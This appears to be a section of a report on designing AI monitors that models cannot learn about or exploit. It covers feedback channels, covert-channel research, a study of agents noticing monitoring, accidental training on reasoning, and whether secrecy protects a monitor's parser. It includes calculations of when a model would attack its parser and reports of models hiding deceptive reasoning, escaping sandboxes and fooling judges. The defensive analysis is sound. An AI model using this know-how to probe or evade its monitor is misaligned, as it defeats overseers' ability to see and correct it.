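In the earlier example, a model gave four log formats prior probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. Suppose it could name a format and learn whether it was right. Guessing from most to least probable, it would find the right one after 0.50 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.10 × 4 = 1.85 guesses on average.

Without replies, the model observes the same thing whether a guess is right or wrong, so its uncertainty stays at 1.74 bits no matter how many guesses it makes.

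Replies also lower the risk of getting caught if wrong guesses leave traces in the telemetry. Suppose reviewers have an independent 30% chance of noticing each wrong guess. A model that gets replies can stop at the right format, so reviewers would notice a wrong guess 22% of the time. A model without replies would have to try all four formats to be sure of including the right one, so it would always make three wrong guesses, and reviewers would notice at least one 66% of the time.

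### Blocked actions

A blocked action is the clearest signal the agent gets back. The agent learns that a check exists and gets some evidence of what it covers. It may be able to work out part of the rule by comparing blocked actions with similar ones that went through. If the harness passes on the blocking program's own error message, the agent can learn more from the wording than from the block itself.

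A designer can use the same wording for every refusal and make fewer blocks depend on the monitor. Lu points out that a network policy can cut off the public internet without any understanding of the agent's plans. Such a policy refuses the same connections whatever the monitor concludes, so its refusals carry no information about the monitor. A supervisor then has to make only the decisions that need judgement.

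In a well-contained test, the laboratory can also choose not to intervene. Lu gives the example of an agent that escapes an inner sandbox but stays inside a controlled environment. Evaluators who receive an alert can then watch more closely without ending the run. The disadvantage is that nothing corrects the agent. Lu would still stop any activity that could affect real systems or that evaluators could no longer monitor adequately.

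A shutdown is also a return signal, though the agent that receives it can no longer act on it. But saved instructions and shared memory can outlast a run and could pass the information to another agent. Lu therefore recommends reviewing any saved state before a restart.

### Delays and full buffers

*A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) analyses how delays can leak information from a high-security system to a low-security one. The low-security system sends messages to the high-security system through a buffer, a temporary store of limited size, and waits for an acknowledgement of each. While the buffer has room, each acknowledgement takes a fixed time. Once it is full, the sender has to wait until the receiver removes a message, so the sender can infer from the wait how fast the receiver is working.

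If the harness waited for the log to accept each record before running the next tool call, a monitor that fell behind would slow the agent down. From the delays, the agent might learn that something was busy and, in principle, that some records took longer to process than others, which would be weak evidence about the parser. This leak occurs only when the receiver is the slowest part of the system, so a monitor that easily keeps up with its agents does not produce it.

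Kang and Moskowitz calculated a worst case in which an adversary has planted cooperating programs on both sides. If the receiving program can delay each acknowledgement by one or two units of time, it can send log₂((1 + √5)/2), or about 0.69 bits, per unit. With an unlimited choice of delays, the rate approaches 1 bit per unit. A monitor would normally leak much less to the model, because its delays aren't chosen to encode a message.

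Their solution, the Pump, sits between the two systems and sends the acknowledgements itself. It adds random delays whose average follows the receiver's recent speed. The distribution of delays must have no upper limit, because an acknowledgement that arrived after a limit would be an unmistakable signal. A buffer that holds n messages reduces the worst-case leak to 1/n of its original size, so a buffer of 100 messages would reduce a leak of 1 bit per unit of time to 0.01 bits.

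Kang and Moskowitz claim that the Pump barely slows traffic when nobody is abusing the channel. But *Covert channel detection using Information Theory* (2011) notes that the random delays only reduce the leak and also slow down honest users. The US Naval Research Laboratory built the device, as Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck recount in their history, *The Pump*.

A strict one-way link has no acknowledgements to delay. Kang and Moskowitz considered such a link unreliable because the sender can't tell when a message fails to arrive. Story and den Besten measured this problem in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026). They built a data diode, a physical one-way link, from about $70 of fibre-optic parts and sent terabytes through it. In 99.99% of cases, packets were lost because the receiving program was too slow. A slow monitor behind a diode therefore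 loses records instead of delaying the agent. The losses often came in clusters, so a spare copy sent straight after the original could be lost too. One basic program completed only 93.89% of its transfers, but others were reliable once properly configured.

The sender's equipment would not transmit without an incoming signal, so Story and den Besten fed it a copy of its own output. This is harmless because the copy contains no information about the receiver. Their test computers also had ordinary network connections for remote control. In a laboratory, a maintenance connection like that would be a return path around the diode, through which information could reach the sender.

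A queue on the agents' side of a diode can still fill up and cause delays. But if the queue empties at a fixed rate, the delays depend only on how much the agents have written.

### How often models notice

*Opening the Box Changes the Cat* (Jalilifard, Raimundo and Rocha, 2026) tested whether agents could infer from such cues that a monitor was reading their reasoning. The agents were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They sent billing emails in one task and sorted support records in the other. The researchers also instructed them to do something unauthorised, which gave the monitor a reason to intervene. Each combination of model, task and cue had 20 runs of 10 episodes, for a planned total of 10,000 episodes. Agents remembered the earlier episodes of a run.

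The five cues were an explicit message about a block for suspicious activity, the same kind of block applied with only 50% probability, a bare timeout, an operation that succeeded but took about five minutes longer, and an unexpected system operation, such as a change being reversed. An AI judge, Claude Opus 5.5, read the agent's reasoning and rated its awareness from 1 to 5. At level 4 the agent considers that a monitor might be reading its reasoning, and at level 5 it is confident of this. Jalilifard and colleagues count either level as noticing. The table shows how often the agent noticed.

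| Cue | Sonnet 4.5, emails | Sonnet 4.5, records | Highest rate for any other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block message | 14.0% | 18.5% | 2.5% |
| Block message, 50% chance | 7.5% | 16.5% | 6.5% |
| Timeout | 3.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Longer operation time | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Unexpected system operation | 2.0% | 25.0% | 2.5% |

The highest rate was 25%, for Sonnet 4.5 after unexpected system operations. In 31 of the 50 combinations of model, task and cue, no episode counted as noticing.

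Jalilifard and colleagues' timing results give little support to their conclusion that even weak traces are enough to detect monitoring. Timeouts led to noticing in at most 3.3% of episodes and longer operation times in at most 1%, and 18 of the 20 timing combinations led to none. The 1% is two episodes out of 200, which could both come from the same run.

Agents occasionally raised the right suspicion after a weak cue, but that doesn't show that the cue caused it. To show that, the researchers would have to compare the rates with those from runs without any cue, but their statistical comparisons use the block message as the baseline. If agents raised the same suspicion in 1% of episodes without a delay, the delay would have given them no information.

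The agents' instructions also made timing cues easier to interpret than they would be in ordinary work. The researchers told the agents that a monitoring system could block suspicious behaviour, and that the tools had no random failures, outages or rate limits. The last point ruled out most of the innocent explanations a timeout usually has. But the researchers also told the agents that the monitor could not see their reasoning, which may have made them less likely to suspect it.

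The scoring could overstate or understate how much the agents noticed. The judge recorded the highest level of awareness each agent reached, so a suspicion that the agent immediately dismissed still counted as noticing. But the judge scored only awareness that the agents wrote down. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that, according to tools that examine its internal computation, Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without mentioning it in its written reasoning. Written reasoning is still useful evidence because, as OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* explains, models have trouble controlling what they write there.

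Jalilifard and colleagues argue that even rare noticing matters when models handle millions of requests a day. That is reasonable, but their percentages apply to agents attempting something forbidden while a monitor intervenes, and such cases should be a small fraction of those requests.

They also describe noticing as Bayesian updating, in which evidence from successive cues accumulates. If the cues were informative and the agents used them well, noticing should have become more common as a run went on. Instead, it was most frequent around the fourth to seventh episodes, and extending runs to 20 episodes made no apparent difference. Opus 4.5, generally the more capable model, also noticed less often than Sonnet 4.5. The three Claude models are no longer current, and newer ones may do better.

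The differences between cues are more useful to a designer than the overall rates. On the records task, Sonnet 4.5's rate was 18.5% with an explicit block message, zero with a bare timeout and 25% when the system unexpectedly did something else. Quietly undoing an agent's work may therefore be more conspicuous than openly refusing it, although this evidence comes from one model on one task. With a bare timeout, however, an honest agent that hits a block by mistake may waste time looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

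The study concerns the presence of a monitor that reads reasoning, which is a fact about coverage (level two), not about the monitor's software. The agents could not have learned about that software from the longer operation times, because the researchers drew the extra delay from a fixed random distribution.

### When people respond

Human responses are slower and harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, its teams should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a September 2026 case in which the monitoring system flagged a breach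 within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the training run continued.

A review like this sends a signal back to the agent only when someone acts on it by pausing the run, withdrawing a permission or changing the prompt. From that action, the agent might learn that the monitor covers a certain activity and roughly how long a response takes. It would learn almost nothing about the log format, since a reviewer has no reason to react differently to a record because it arrived as JSON rather than MessagePack.

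Pauses also have other causes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) mentions pausing internal training when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards. A designer can make pauses less informative by making routine maintenance look the same to the agent as a response to an alert. It probably matters more to keep discussions of alerts out of tickets and chat channels that agents can search, because one paragraph in an incident ticket could reveal far more than the timing of a pause.

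### When a verdict becomes a reward

Training can carry information from the monitor to the model even if the model never sees a block or a delay. Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the monitor's flags lower those scores, they influence the next version of the model. Jalilifard and colleagues note that flagged reasoning can help teach a model to avoid unsafe behaviour, which gives laboratories a reason to use the flags in training.

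Each verdict carries little information, but the total can be large. If a monitor flags 1% of episodes, a yes-or-no verdict carries at most 0.08 bits on average. A million verdicts could carry up to about 80,000 bits, far more than the 1.74 bits needed to identify the format in the earlier example. But if the judge would flag the same episodes whatever the format, then no number of verdicts gives any information about the format.

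The verdicts carry information about what the judge flags, so training could teach a model about the monitor's coverage and thresholds (levels two and six), perhaps as a habit that the model couldn't put into words. If a fault in the stack made the judge consistently miss some kind of behaviour, training could reinforce that behaviour without the model identifying the fault.

Laboratories have accidentally let models' written reasoning affect their training scores. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses an error at OpenAI, where some graders (AI models that score attempts during training) could read this reasoning. The affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar error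 at Anthropic that exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward function. It affected three models and went unnoticed for a long time. A monitor's verdicts could enter training in the same way, although these graders were not the laboratories' monitors.

OpenAI found that the error had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and its measure of how much the reasoning revealed stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence that the error did little harm, but warns that an effect too small to measure could still matter in a very large training run. In its hypothetical example, a model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts, gets a worse score only in those, and gradually stops mentioning them. That would be about 15 in a million attempts overall, though Redwood's review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because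 of an arithmetic slip. Redwood roughly estimates a 3% chance that the error suppressed mentions of such goals, or of something similarly concerning.

A designer can keep the monitor's verdicts out of the training scores, as Lu's silent monitoring requires, and have software check that they stay out. OpenAI found its error by running a new automatic check on earlier training. Even with the verdicts kept out, Redwood Research notes that rewards based only on a model's outputs can also change its written reasoning. A laboratory that wants to train on flagged behaviour could use one judge for scoring and another for monitoring, although two judges built from similar models may miss the same things.

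### What the link cannot withhold

With a strict one-way link, the model can guess which parser the monitor uses, but it can't find out whether it was right or use one guess to improve the next. This assumes that no blocks, pauses or rewards depend on the monitor.

A one-way link can't hide what a model already knows about its monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects. The documents also described a monitor that reads reasoning, and they threatened a shutdown if it detected concealment. They contained no examples of disguised reasoning, and no reward discouraged the model from reasoning openly. The model still made its strategy harder to read, without any reply from a monitor, and the monitor caught only 39.5% of its deceptive answers. Further training reversed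 the effect.

A one-way link also doesn't stop a correct guess from having an effect. As in the Log4j case, text that triggers a flaw in the receiving program does so whether or not the sender learns of it. With the priors in the example, the model's first guess is right half the time, and in those cases it doesn't need a reply.

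## Whether keeping the stack secret adds security

A laboratory that hides its monitor's components from a model should still expect the model to guess some of them correctly. Nineteenth-century armies faced a similar problem. The telegraph had made them depend on ciphers, and an enemy could learn how a cipher worked by capturing a codebook.

### Kerckhoffs and his successors

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. The second, which cryptographers now call Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the cipher must "not demand secrecy" (as translated in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*) and may fall into enemy hands without inconvenience. This applies to the method, which everyone in an army shares. The key, a short value that determines how the method scrambles a particular message, must stay secret,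 and Kerckhoffs also required that users be able to change it at will.

In the 1940s the mathematician Claude Shannon reduced this to the assumption that the enemy knows the system. The American security researcher Steven Bellovin later advised designers to assume that their opponents know the system in detail. He recalled a former US National Security Agency official telling him that people there assumed the first unit of any new device went to the Kremlin.

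Kerckhoffs, Shannon and Bellovin tell designers to assume that an attacker knows the system, so a laboratory could follow all three and still publish nothing. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder went further in 1975. Their eight design principles for secure computer systems include open design, under which the design should not be secret. Protection should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard, so that many reviewers can examine the design without weakening the protection and sceptical users can check it. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep a widely distributed system secret. That reason hardly applies to a monitor that one laboratory runs for itself, so the case for publishing a monitor's design depends mostly on the value of review.

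*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) counts open design among the five principles that still thrive. Smith's example is the Advanced Encryption Standard, which the US government adopted after an open process that published the tests and analyses behind the choice. The NSA resisted open designs for decades but now uses this one for classified information. Smith also praises "minimize secrets", a principle that Saltzer and Frans Kaashoek added in 2009, which says that secrets should be few, easy to change and hard to guess. Each secret adds to the work of running a system, and Smith mentions a fighter jet project that was very hard to administer because it needed dozens of separately managed keys.

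### Testing the argument on a monitor

The usual argument for Kerckhoffs's principle has four premises: many people know a design, a leak of the design is hard to notice, the design is hard to replace, and a key is easy to replace. If all four are true, a designer should make security depend on the key.

Many people know how a monitor works, including the engineers who build it, the reviewers who use it and any outside testers. If 60 people know the design and each has an independent 1% chance of disclosing it in a given year, the chance of at least one disclosure is 45%. But a disclosure matters here only if it reaches the monitored model, which doesn't happen when an engineer describes the parser to a friend. The model may also learn the design when every employee is discreet, if a design document is in a folder that agents can search. The number of written copies of the design is therefore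 a better guide to the risk than the number of people who know it.

Leaks are hard to notice in computing. In a 2004 post to the security mailing list Full Disclosure, Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity wrote that the owner of a hacked computer may never notice the hack, whereas the owner of a stolen chair will miss it. A model can learn about its monitor without any break-in to detect, because a description can enter the training data through a blog post or an old transcript. The laboratory will find out only if it tests for that knowledge and the model reveals it. Suppose each new model has an independent 15% chance of picking up a usable description. The chance that at least one of six successive models does so is then 62%. Filtering the training data would lower this chance, but the laboratory would still have trouble checking whether the filter had worked.

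The premise that a system is hard to replace is weaker for a monitor than for a military cipher. An army has to re-equip every unit that uses a cipher, while a laboratory can replace a parser centrally. The new parser still needs testing and may have to read old records, of which there can be many (Anthropic searched 481 million stored transcripts). Settings are easier to change than products, though a new threshold for the judge also changes how many alerts people have to read.

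Secrecy is more useful when the stack is easy to replace, because a laboratory can then make the model's knowledge out of date. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, recommends that defenders change their defences at unpredictable times, as long as the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. One drawback is that a replacement parser may have bugs that the old one lacked.

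A monitor's keys are as cheap to replace as a cipher's. The difficulty is that they don't protect the parser.

### A parser has no key

A sound cipher protects a message even from an enemy who knows the method, as long as the key stays secret. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the enemy has almost no chance of guessing it. The identity of a parser is much easier to guess. A choice among 100 equally likely parsers would have 6.6 bits of entropy, compared with 18.8 bits for a random four-letter password. A real choice among them has less than 6.6 bits because some parsers are much more popular than others.

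The monitor may use a key to authenticate records, which confirms that a record came from the harness and that nobody changed it on the way. But the model wrote some of the contents, so an authenticated record can still contain text that triggers a flaw in the parser.

A designer who applies Kerckhoffs's principle strictly can't rely on a secret to protect the parser. The parser is secure against a model that knows which one it is only if the model's text can't reach an exploitable flaw. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) points out that nobody knows how to build perfect systems, and that security engineers plan accordingly. A laboratory that can't rule out flaws in its parser has an understandable reason to hide which parser it uses. Hiding it lowers the chance that the model will exploit a remaining flaw, but by much less than a secret key would.

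Other parts of a monitor do have something like a key. If a laboratory uses fresh random numbers to choose transcripts for review, a model can know the method and the sampling rate without knowing whether anyone will read a particular transcript.

The AI judge fits the principle less well. Hall and colleagues discuss Goodhart's law, an adage from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They know of no good parallel to it in security research, where a system would become less useful just because its full details are public. A judge's scoring instructions may be one, because a model that knew them could write reasoning to suit them. But keeping them secret would help only against attacks that depend on their wording. The METR staff member who tested Anthropic's monitoring fooled the judges with basic jailbreaks, which suggests that some attacks need little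 knowledge of the instructions.

### Hidden pits and hidden cameras

Programmers often say there is no security through obscurity, but people were told in the Second World War that loose lips sink ships. Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief counsellor for privacy in the Clinton administration, tried to explain when each view is right.

One of Swire's examples is a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. It works well the first time an intruder comes, but an intruder who survives can avoid it next time and tell others where it is. Swire concludes that hidden defences work best when attackers have only one attempt, learn little from it and can't share what they learn. Computer systems usually face the opposite conditions. Swire reported in 2001 that the US military's computers came under attack more than 10,000 times a month. A trap that works ten times will probably not keep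 working against an adversary who tries that often.

A hidden camera is different from a pit because an intruder can pass it many times without learning that it is there. Swire therefore thinks open designs may be right for firewalls and packaged software, while surveillance methods should usually stay confidential. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) objects that estimating how much attackers learn is harder than Swire admits, and that defenders who guess too low will make bad decisions. In a comment on the post, Swire agreed that this is often hard to estimate, but called surveillance the one clear case for secrecy.

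A monitor's coverage is like a camera's position, since a model that doesn't know which actions the monitor records can't reliably avoid them. Its parser is more like a firewall, because it has to handle text from a possible adversary. A laboratory could reasonably hide the coverage while assuming that the model knows the parser.

Swire's three conditions give a mixed answer on whether hiding the parser adds security. The model has many attempts, because thousands of agents produce telemetry all day, but it learns little from them if a strict one-way link keeps it from seeing whether they worked. Agents may be able to share information through saved files, but they would then have little to share. Hiding the parser also forces the model to guess, which makes an attack more visible and less likely to succeed.

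In another post, *Re: Security & Obscurity* (2004), Aitel objected to one of Swire's examples, arguing that an attacker can run a program as many times as necessary. Swire replied that this isn't always possible, for example when the program runs on someone else's system. Both points apply to a monitor, because a model can't experiment freely on the monitor itself but may be able to study a copy of its parser if it knows which public library the monitor uses. Secrecy prevents this only while the model doesn't know the library, and popular libraries are the easiest to guess. A parser that the laboratory wrote itself has no public copy, but fewer people have looked for its flaws.

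Swire also notes that a defender can give away a hidden camera by publishing its pictures, since intruders can work out its position from the angle. An incident report that explains how a laboratory caught a model can similarly reveal how the laboratory monitors its models. In the First World War, British intelligence decrypted a German telegram that offered Mexico an alliance against the United States, then hid its codebreaking by making the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government. A laboratory shouldn't imitate that deception, but it may have to choose between explaining an incident fully and protecting its methods.

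The value of secrecy also depends on the adversary's skill. Swire advises defenders in wartime to assume that the enemy knows every flaw the defenders know. He adds that many ordinary hackers follow a script and give up when one step fails. A weak model may be unable to exploit a flaw even if it knows the exact product. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were closer in skill to Swire's wartime enemy.

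### When disclosure helps

Swire developed these ideas into a more general model in 2004. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, he asks how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. The answers combine into four cases, which the last column of the table applies to a monitor.

| Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Swire's name for the case | Example from a monitor |
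|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Open source | Code for a general-purpose parser that many organisations use |
| High | Low | Military | A list of actions that the monitor doesn't record |
| High | High | Information sharing | An unrepaired flaw in a library that several laboratories use |
| Low | Low | Public domain | The fact that a monitor keeps logs |

Disclosure helps defenders most when a system has many independent users and nobody can warn only the friendly ones or order them to install a repair. A laboratory is closer to the military case, since it knows who maintains its monitor and can privately tell them to fix a flaw the same day. The main security benefit of publishing the laboratory's own code would be that outsiders might find flaws its staff had missed.

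Shostack + Friends Blog observes that Swire ranks these effects only as high or low. To compare them, a laboratory would need to estimate f, the probability that the parser has a flaw the model could exploit, and p, the probability that the model identifies the parser. If the model needs to identify the parser to exploit it, the risk is about f × p, which is 5% when f is 10% and p is 50%. Publishing the design raises p to 100%, so it makes the monitor safer only if outside review reduces f to less than 5%.

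The more likely the model is to identify the parser without publication, the less risk outside review has to remove to make publication worthwhile. Review has to remove only 10% of the risk if the model would have identified the parser 90% of the time anyway, but 95% if the model would have identified it 5% of the time.

This calculation gives different results for a public library and a laboratory's own code. Anyone can already review the library, so announcing that the monitor uses it would raise p without bringing much new review. Hiding the choice therefore loses little review, but it also adds little security if the library is the obvious guess. The laboratory's own code gets no public review unless the laboratory publishes it. Keeping that code secret loses more review, but it also adds more security because the model is less likely to know the code.

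Uncertainty might also deter an attack. Suppose the model weighs what it would gain by exploiting the parser against what it would lose if reviewers noticed a failed attempt, and that they notice 30% of failures. An attack is worthwhile if

p × gain > (1 − p) × 0.3 × loss.

A model that is 95% sure which parser its monitor uses has reason to attack if the gain from success is more than 1.6% of the loss from being caught. The threshold rises to 30% of the loss if the model is 50% sure, and to 2.7 times the loss if it is 10% sure. These figures assume that the model weighs gains and losses this way and that reviewers notice 30% of failed attacks. If reviewers noticed only 1%, a model that was 50% sure would attack for a gain of 1% of the loss. Hiding the parser is therefore a weak deterrent if reviewers rarely investigate the strange records that wrong guesses leave behind.

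Experimental evidence on hiding a design is scarce. The closest comparison is with research on disclosing flaws. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on fully disclosed software flaws with attacks on flaws that had only limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack after a flaw was reported. A post on an LSE blog, apparently about the same research, adds that the total number of attacks was about the same, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws started sooner but ended sooner. The post attributes the earlier end to faster countermeasures.

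These findings support the idea that secrecy delays attackers, but they only partly apply to a monitor, because the countermeasures had to reach many separate organisations, which is when a public announcement is most useful. A laboratory can get the same benefit by telling its own engineers.

### What secrecy costs

Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-built system can make attacks harder, but they argue that relying on secrecy is risky at best and can create a false sense of security. They also argue, from decades of experience in computer security, that secrecy tends to weaken systems indirectly because fewer people find and report mistakes.

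Organisations were too confident that anonymising data protected the people in it. They published anonymised records, including Netflix viewing histories, and researchers showed that people in them could be identified. Experts had raised doubts much earlier, but organisations changed their practice only after researchers demonstrated the attacks. Engineers may similarly dismiss a theoretical worry about their parser until they see the parser fail. If the monitor is secret, the laboratory has to arrange that demonstration itself.

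Publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will review it. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that open source improves security only if people study the code and developers repair flaws promptly. One laboratory's monitor code may interest few outsiders other than those who want to attack it. Paid review is more dependable and doesn't require publishing the code.

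Publication is also harder to reverse than secrecy. A laboratory can publish next year what it keeps secret today, but it can't delete every copy of a published design or remove it from models already trained on it. This is a reason to start with limited disclosure while a laboratory is unsure which is safer, though a poor one for postponing outside review indefinitely.

Laboratories may keep the stack secret for reasons other than security. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* describes a later article in which Swire separates the effect of disclosure on security from its effect on competition. The two effects are largely independent, so a laboratory might hide a detail because it would help a rival and call this a security measure. Swire's 2001 draft also argues that companies with monopoly power and government agencies tend to keep more information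 secret than is good for society. An outsider can test a laboratory's explanation by asking which attack a particular disclosure would make easier.

Hall and colleagues conclude that AI developers in general should learn from the security community's gradual move towards transparency. They recommend clear procedures for reporting flaws, better protection for researchers, and explicit descriptions of what a system does not protect against. They don't think every detail should be public, and they regard training data and metrics as cases where AI differs from ordinary security.

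Their paper is only indirect evidence about monitors. It covers transparency in AI and explicitly leaves aside how to build secure AI systems. It mostly discusses regulators, researchers, companies and the public as audiences. A model that reads about its own monitor differs from these audiences because it may be both the adversary and the author of the monitor's input. An explicit list of what a monitor doesn't cover would be very useful to an auditor and, for the same reason, to a misaligned model.

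### Informing auditors without informing the model

This conflict will become more urgent as outside audits become compulsory. Illinois's SB 315, for example, requires annual independent audits from 2028. To judge a monitor, auditors need to know what it covers, how the laboratory has configured it and which gaps the staff already know about. A description of the product would not have revealed that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off on some platforms.

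With inside access, the METR staff member found a flaw in how Anthropic sorted agent traffic that outsiders with only public information would probably have missed. This is some evidence that confidential review works, and it shows that a laboratory can get outside review without publishing its design. However, one successful exercise doesn't show how many flaws such reviews miss.

Hall and colleagues note that companies often hire outside security auditors and commit in advance to publishing their reports. Without that commitment, a company could withhold a bad result. But a full public report on a monitor could also end up in the next model's training data. An auditor could therefore publish the scope of the audit, the methods, the number and severity of the findings, and whether the laboratory had fixed the previous year's problems, while keeping component names, settings and unrepaired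 gaps confidential. Anthropic similarly left the details of known gaps out of its public risk account.

The public then has to trust the auditor about the confidential part. Publishing a cryptographic hash of that part, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text, would help a little, because a regulator who later obtained the text could check that it was the one the auditor had signed. The hash wouldn't show whether the auditor did the work well.

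Confidential documents can also leak through ordinary office habits. An auditor who pastes the confidential part of the report into an AI assistant may be giving it to the monitored model, or to a company that trains on its users' conversations. The audit contract should specify which AI tools the auditor may use and what happens to the transcripts. The laboratory should keep the report where the monitored agents can't search it.

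Disclosure can also happen in stages. Under coordinated disclosure, which is common in computer security, researchers report a flaw privately and publish it after the developer has had time to fix it. This works well for a flaw in a parser, but less well for a weakness that nobody knows how to fix, such as an AI judge's susceptibility to persuasive text, because it may never be safe to publish. Hall and colleagues mention Sam Marks's suggestion that AI may resemble biosecurity more than computer security, because vulnerabilities in AI and biosecurity are similarly hard to fix.

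The table compares the three policies for a parser the laboratory wrote itself. Its probabilities are invented to show how the choice of policy depends on them.

| | Secrecy | Confidential disclosure | Full publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can look for flaws | The laboratory's staff | Staff, auditors and invited testers | Anyone |
| Who can check the laboratory's claims | Nobody outside | The auditor | Anyone with the skill |
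| How the model might learn the design | Internal files and accidental leaks | The same, plus mistakes by auditors | Public documents |
| Chance of an exploitable flaw (f) | 10% | 4% | 3% |
| Chance that the model identifies the parser (p) | 50% | 55% | 100% |
| Risk (f × p) | 5% | 2.2% | 3% |

Here confidential disclosure is safest because the auditors find most of the flaws that the public would find, while the model learns only slightly more. If public review reduced the chance of a flaw to 1%, full publication would be safest. If the auditors were careless with the documents and found almost nothing, secrecy could be better than confidential disclosure. Nobody has measured these probabilities for a real monitor, so a laboratory that chooses secrecy for security is guessing how much outside reviewers would find and how much its models already know.

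A laboratory can also set different disclosure policies for different parts of the stack. It could publish general-purpose code that other organisations might use and improve, and show auditors the monitor's coverage, settings and known gaps. It has no reason to include keys or the random numbers that select transcripts in an audit report, because an auditor can check how the laboratory generates and protects them without learning their values.

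## Designing a monitor that stays secure when the model knows it

A designer who expects the model to learn about its monitor can first sort the monitor's details by how well the laboratory could keep them secret and how easily it could change them after a leak.

| Fact | Can the laboratory keep it from the model? | Cost of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Keys that authenticate records | Yes, if only a few programs hold them | Low: generate a new key |
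| Which transcripts people will review | Yes, if software chooses them at random after a session ends | None: every choice is new |
| Held-out test cases, which are transcripts with known misbehaviour for checking the AI judge | Yes, until one gets into training data or a shared folder | Moderate: staff write new ones |
| Record format | Probably not: standards, prompts and error messages reveal it | High: every program that reads or writes records has to change |
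| Libraries | Probably not: the popular ones are easy to guess | High: replacements need testing |
| Architecture | Probably not: code and design documents describe it | Very high: engineers rebuild the system |

The monitor's security should depend on keeping only the keys, the choice of transcripts and the test cases secret, because the laboratory can restore security after a leak by replacing whichever of these was exposed. It can still leave the record format unpublished, but it should not count this as protection when deciding whether the monitor is safe enough.

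Random sampling relies on a replaceable secret, the choice of transcripts to review, and can work even when the model knows the method. Suppose people review a random 1% of transcripts, and a model spreads a harmful project over 300 of them. Even if the model knows the sampling rate, the chance that someone reads at least one of the 300 is 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The reviewer still has to recognise what the transcript shows. The selection must also stay unpredictable, because a model that could predict the sample could avoid it entirely.

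The score at which the judge raises an alert is harder to classify. Engineers can change it in a minute, but training on the judge's verdicts could reveal it, so it is safer to assume the model knows it.

### Records that are hard to get wrong

When the model knows for certain which parser the monitor uses, the risk is the chance that the parser has a flaw the model can exploit. *The Rule Of 2*, a guideline from Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, limits the damage from such flaws by letting code combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy input, a programming language that doesn't protect memory, and high privilege. A monitor's parser always has untrustworthy input because the model writes part of it. The rule would still allow one of the other two, but the parser can usually do without both.

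The design starts with the record format. For example, a format for tool calls might have six fields: a sequence number, a time, an agent identifier, one of 12 event codes, a text length, and up to 16 kilobytes of text. Each number has a fixed size, and records can't contain other records. The specification defines every possible value, so programmers have little room to interpret it differently.

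Fixed limits prevent a record from using unlimited memory or processing time. But if the software cut off commands at the 16-kilobyte limit, a model that knew the limit could put the important part after it. The logging layer should instead split long text into several numbered records.

Each record should also have only one valid encoding. Some formats allow a field to appear twice, and one program may keep the first value while another keeps the last. A rule and a database could then read different commands for the same agent action, although both received the same bytes.

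### Rejecting instead of repairing

The parser should check the whole record before any other program uses it, and reject it if anything is wrong. Many parsers try to repair bad input, for example by guessing where a missing quotation mark belongs. This is helpful in a web browser, but every repair gives an adversary more behaviour to study.

A monitor can be strict about record format because the laboratory's own serializer writes every record. The model chooses the text inside a record but not its structure, so a malformed record means something has broken or someone is attacking the system.

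A model that found a way to damage records could hide its actions if the parser silently dropped the bad ones. The monitor should therefore raise an alert for each rejection and store the original bytes where no program will interpret them automatically. The stored copy is more important behind a one-way link, because the parser can't request the record again.

### Safer languages and proofs

A memory-safe language prevents a program from reading or writing outside the memory that belongs to a piece of data. C and C++ lack this protection, so a wrong length in a record can make the parser overwrite other data, which sometimes lets an attacker take control of the program. *The Rule Of 2* cites Microsoft's finding that about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixes each year are memory-safety flaws. In Chromium, all but about 5 of 130 public critical bugs were obviously due to memory corruption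 as of March 2019.

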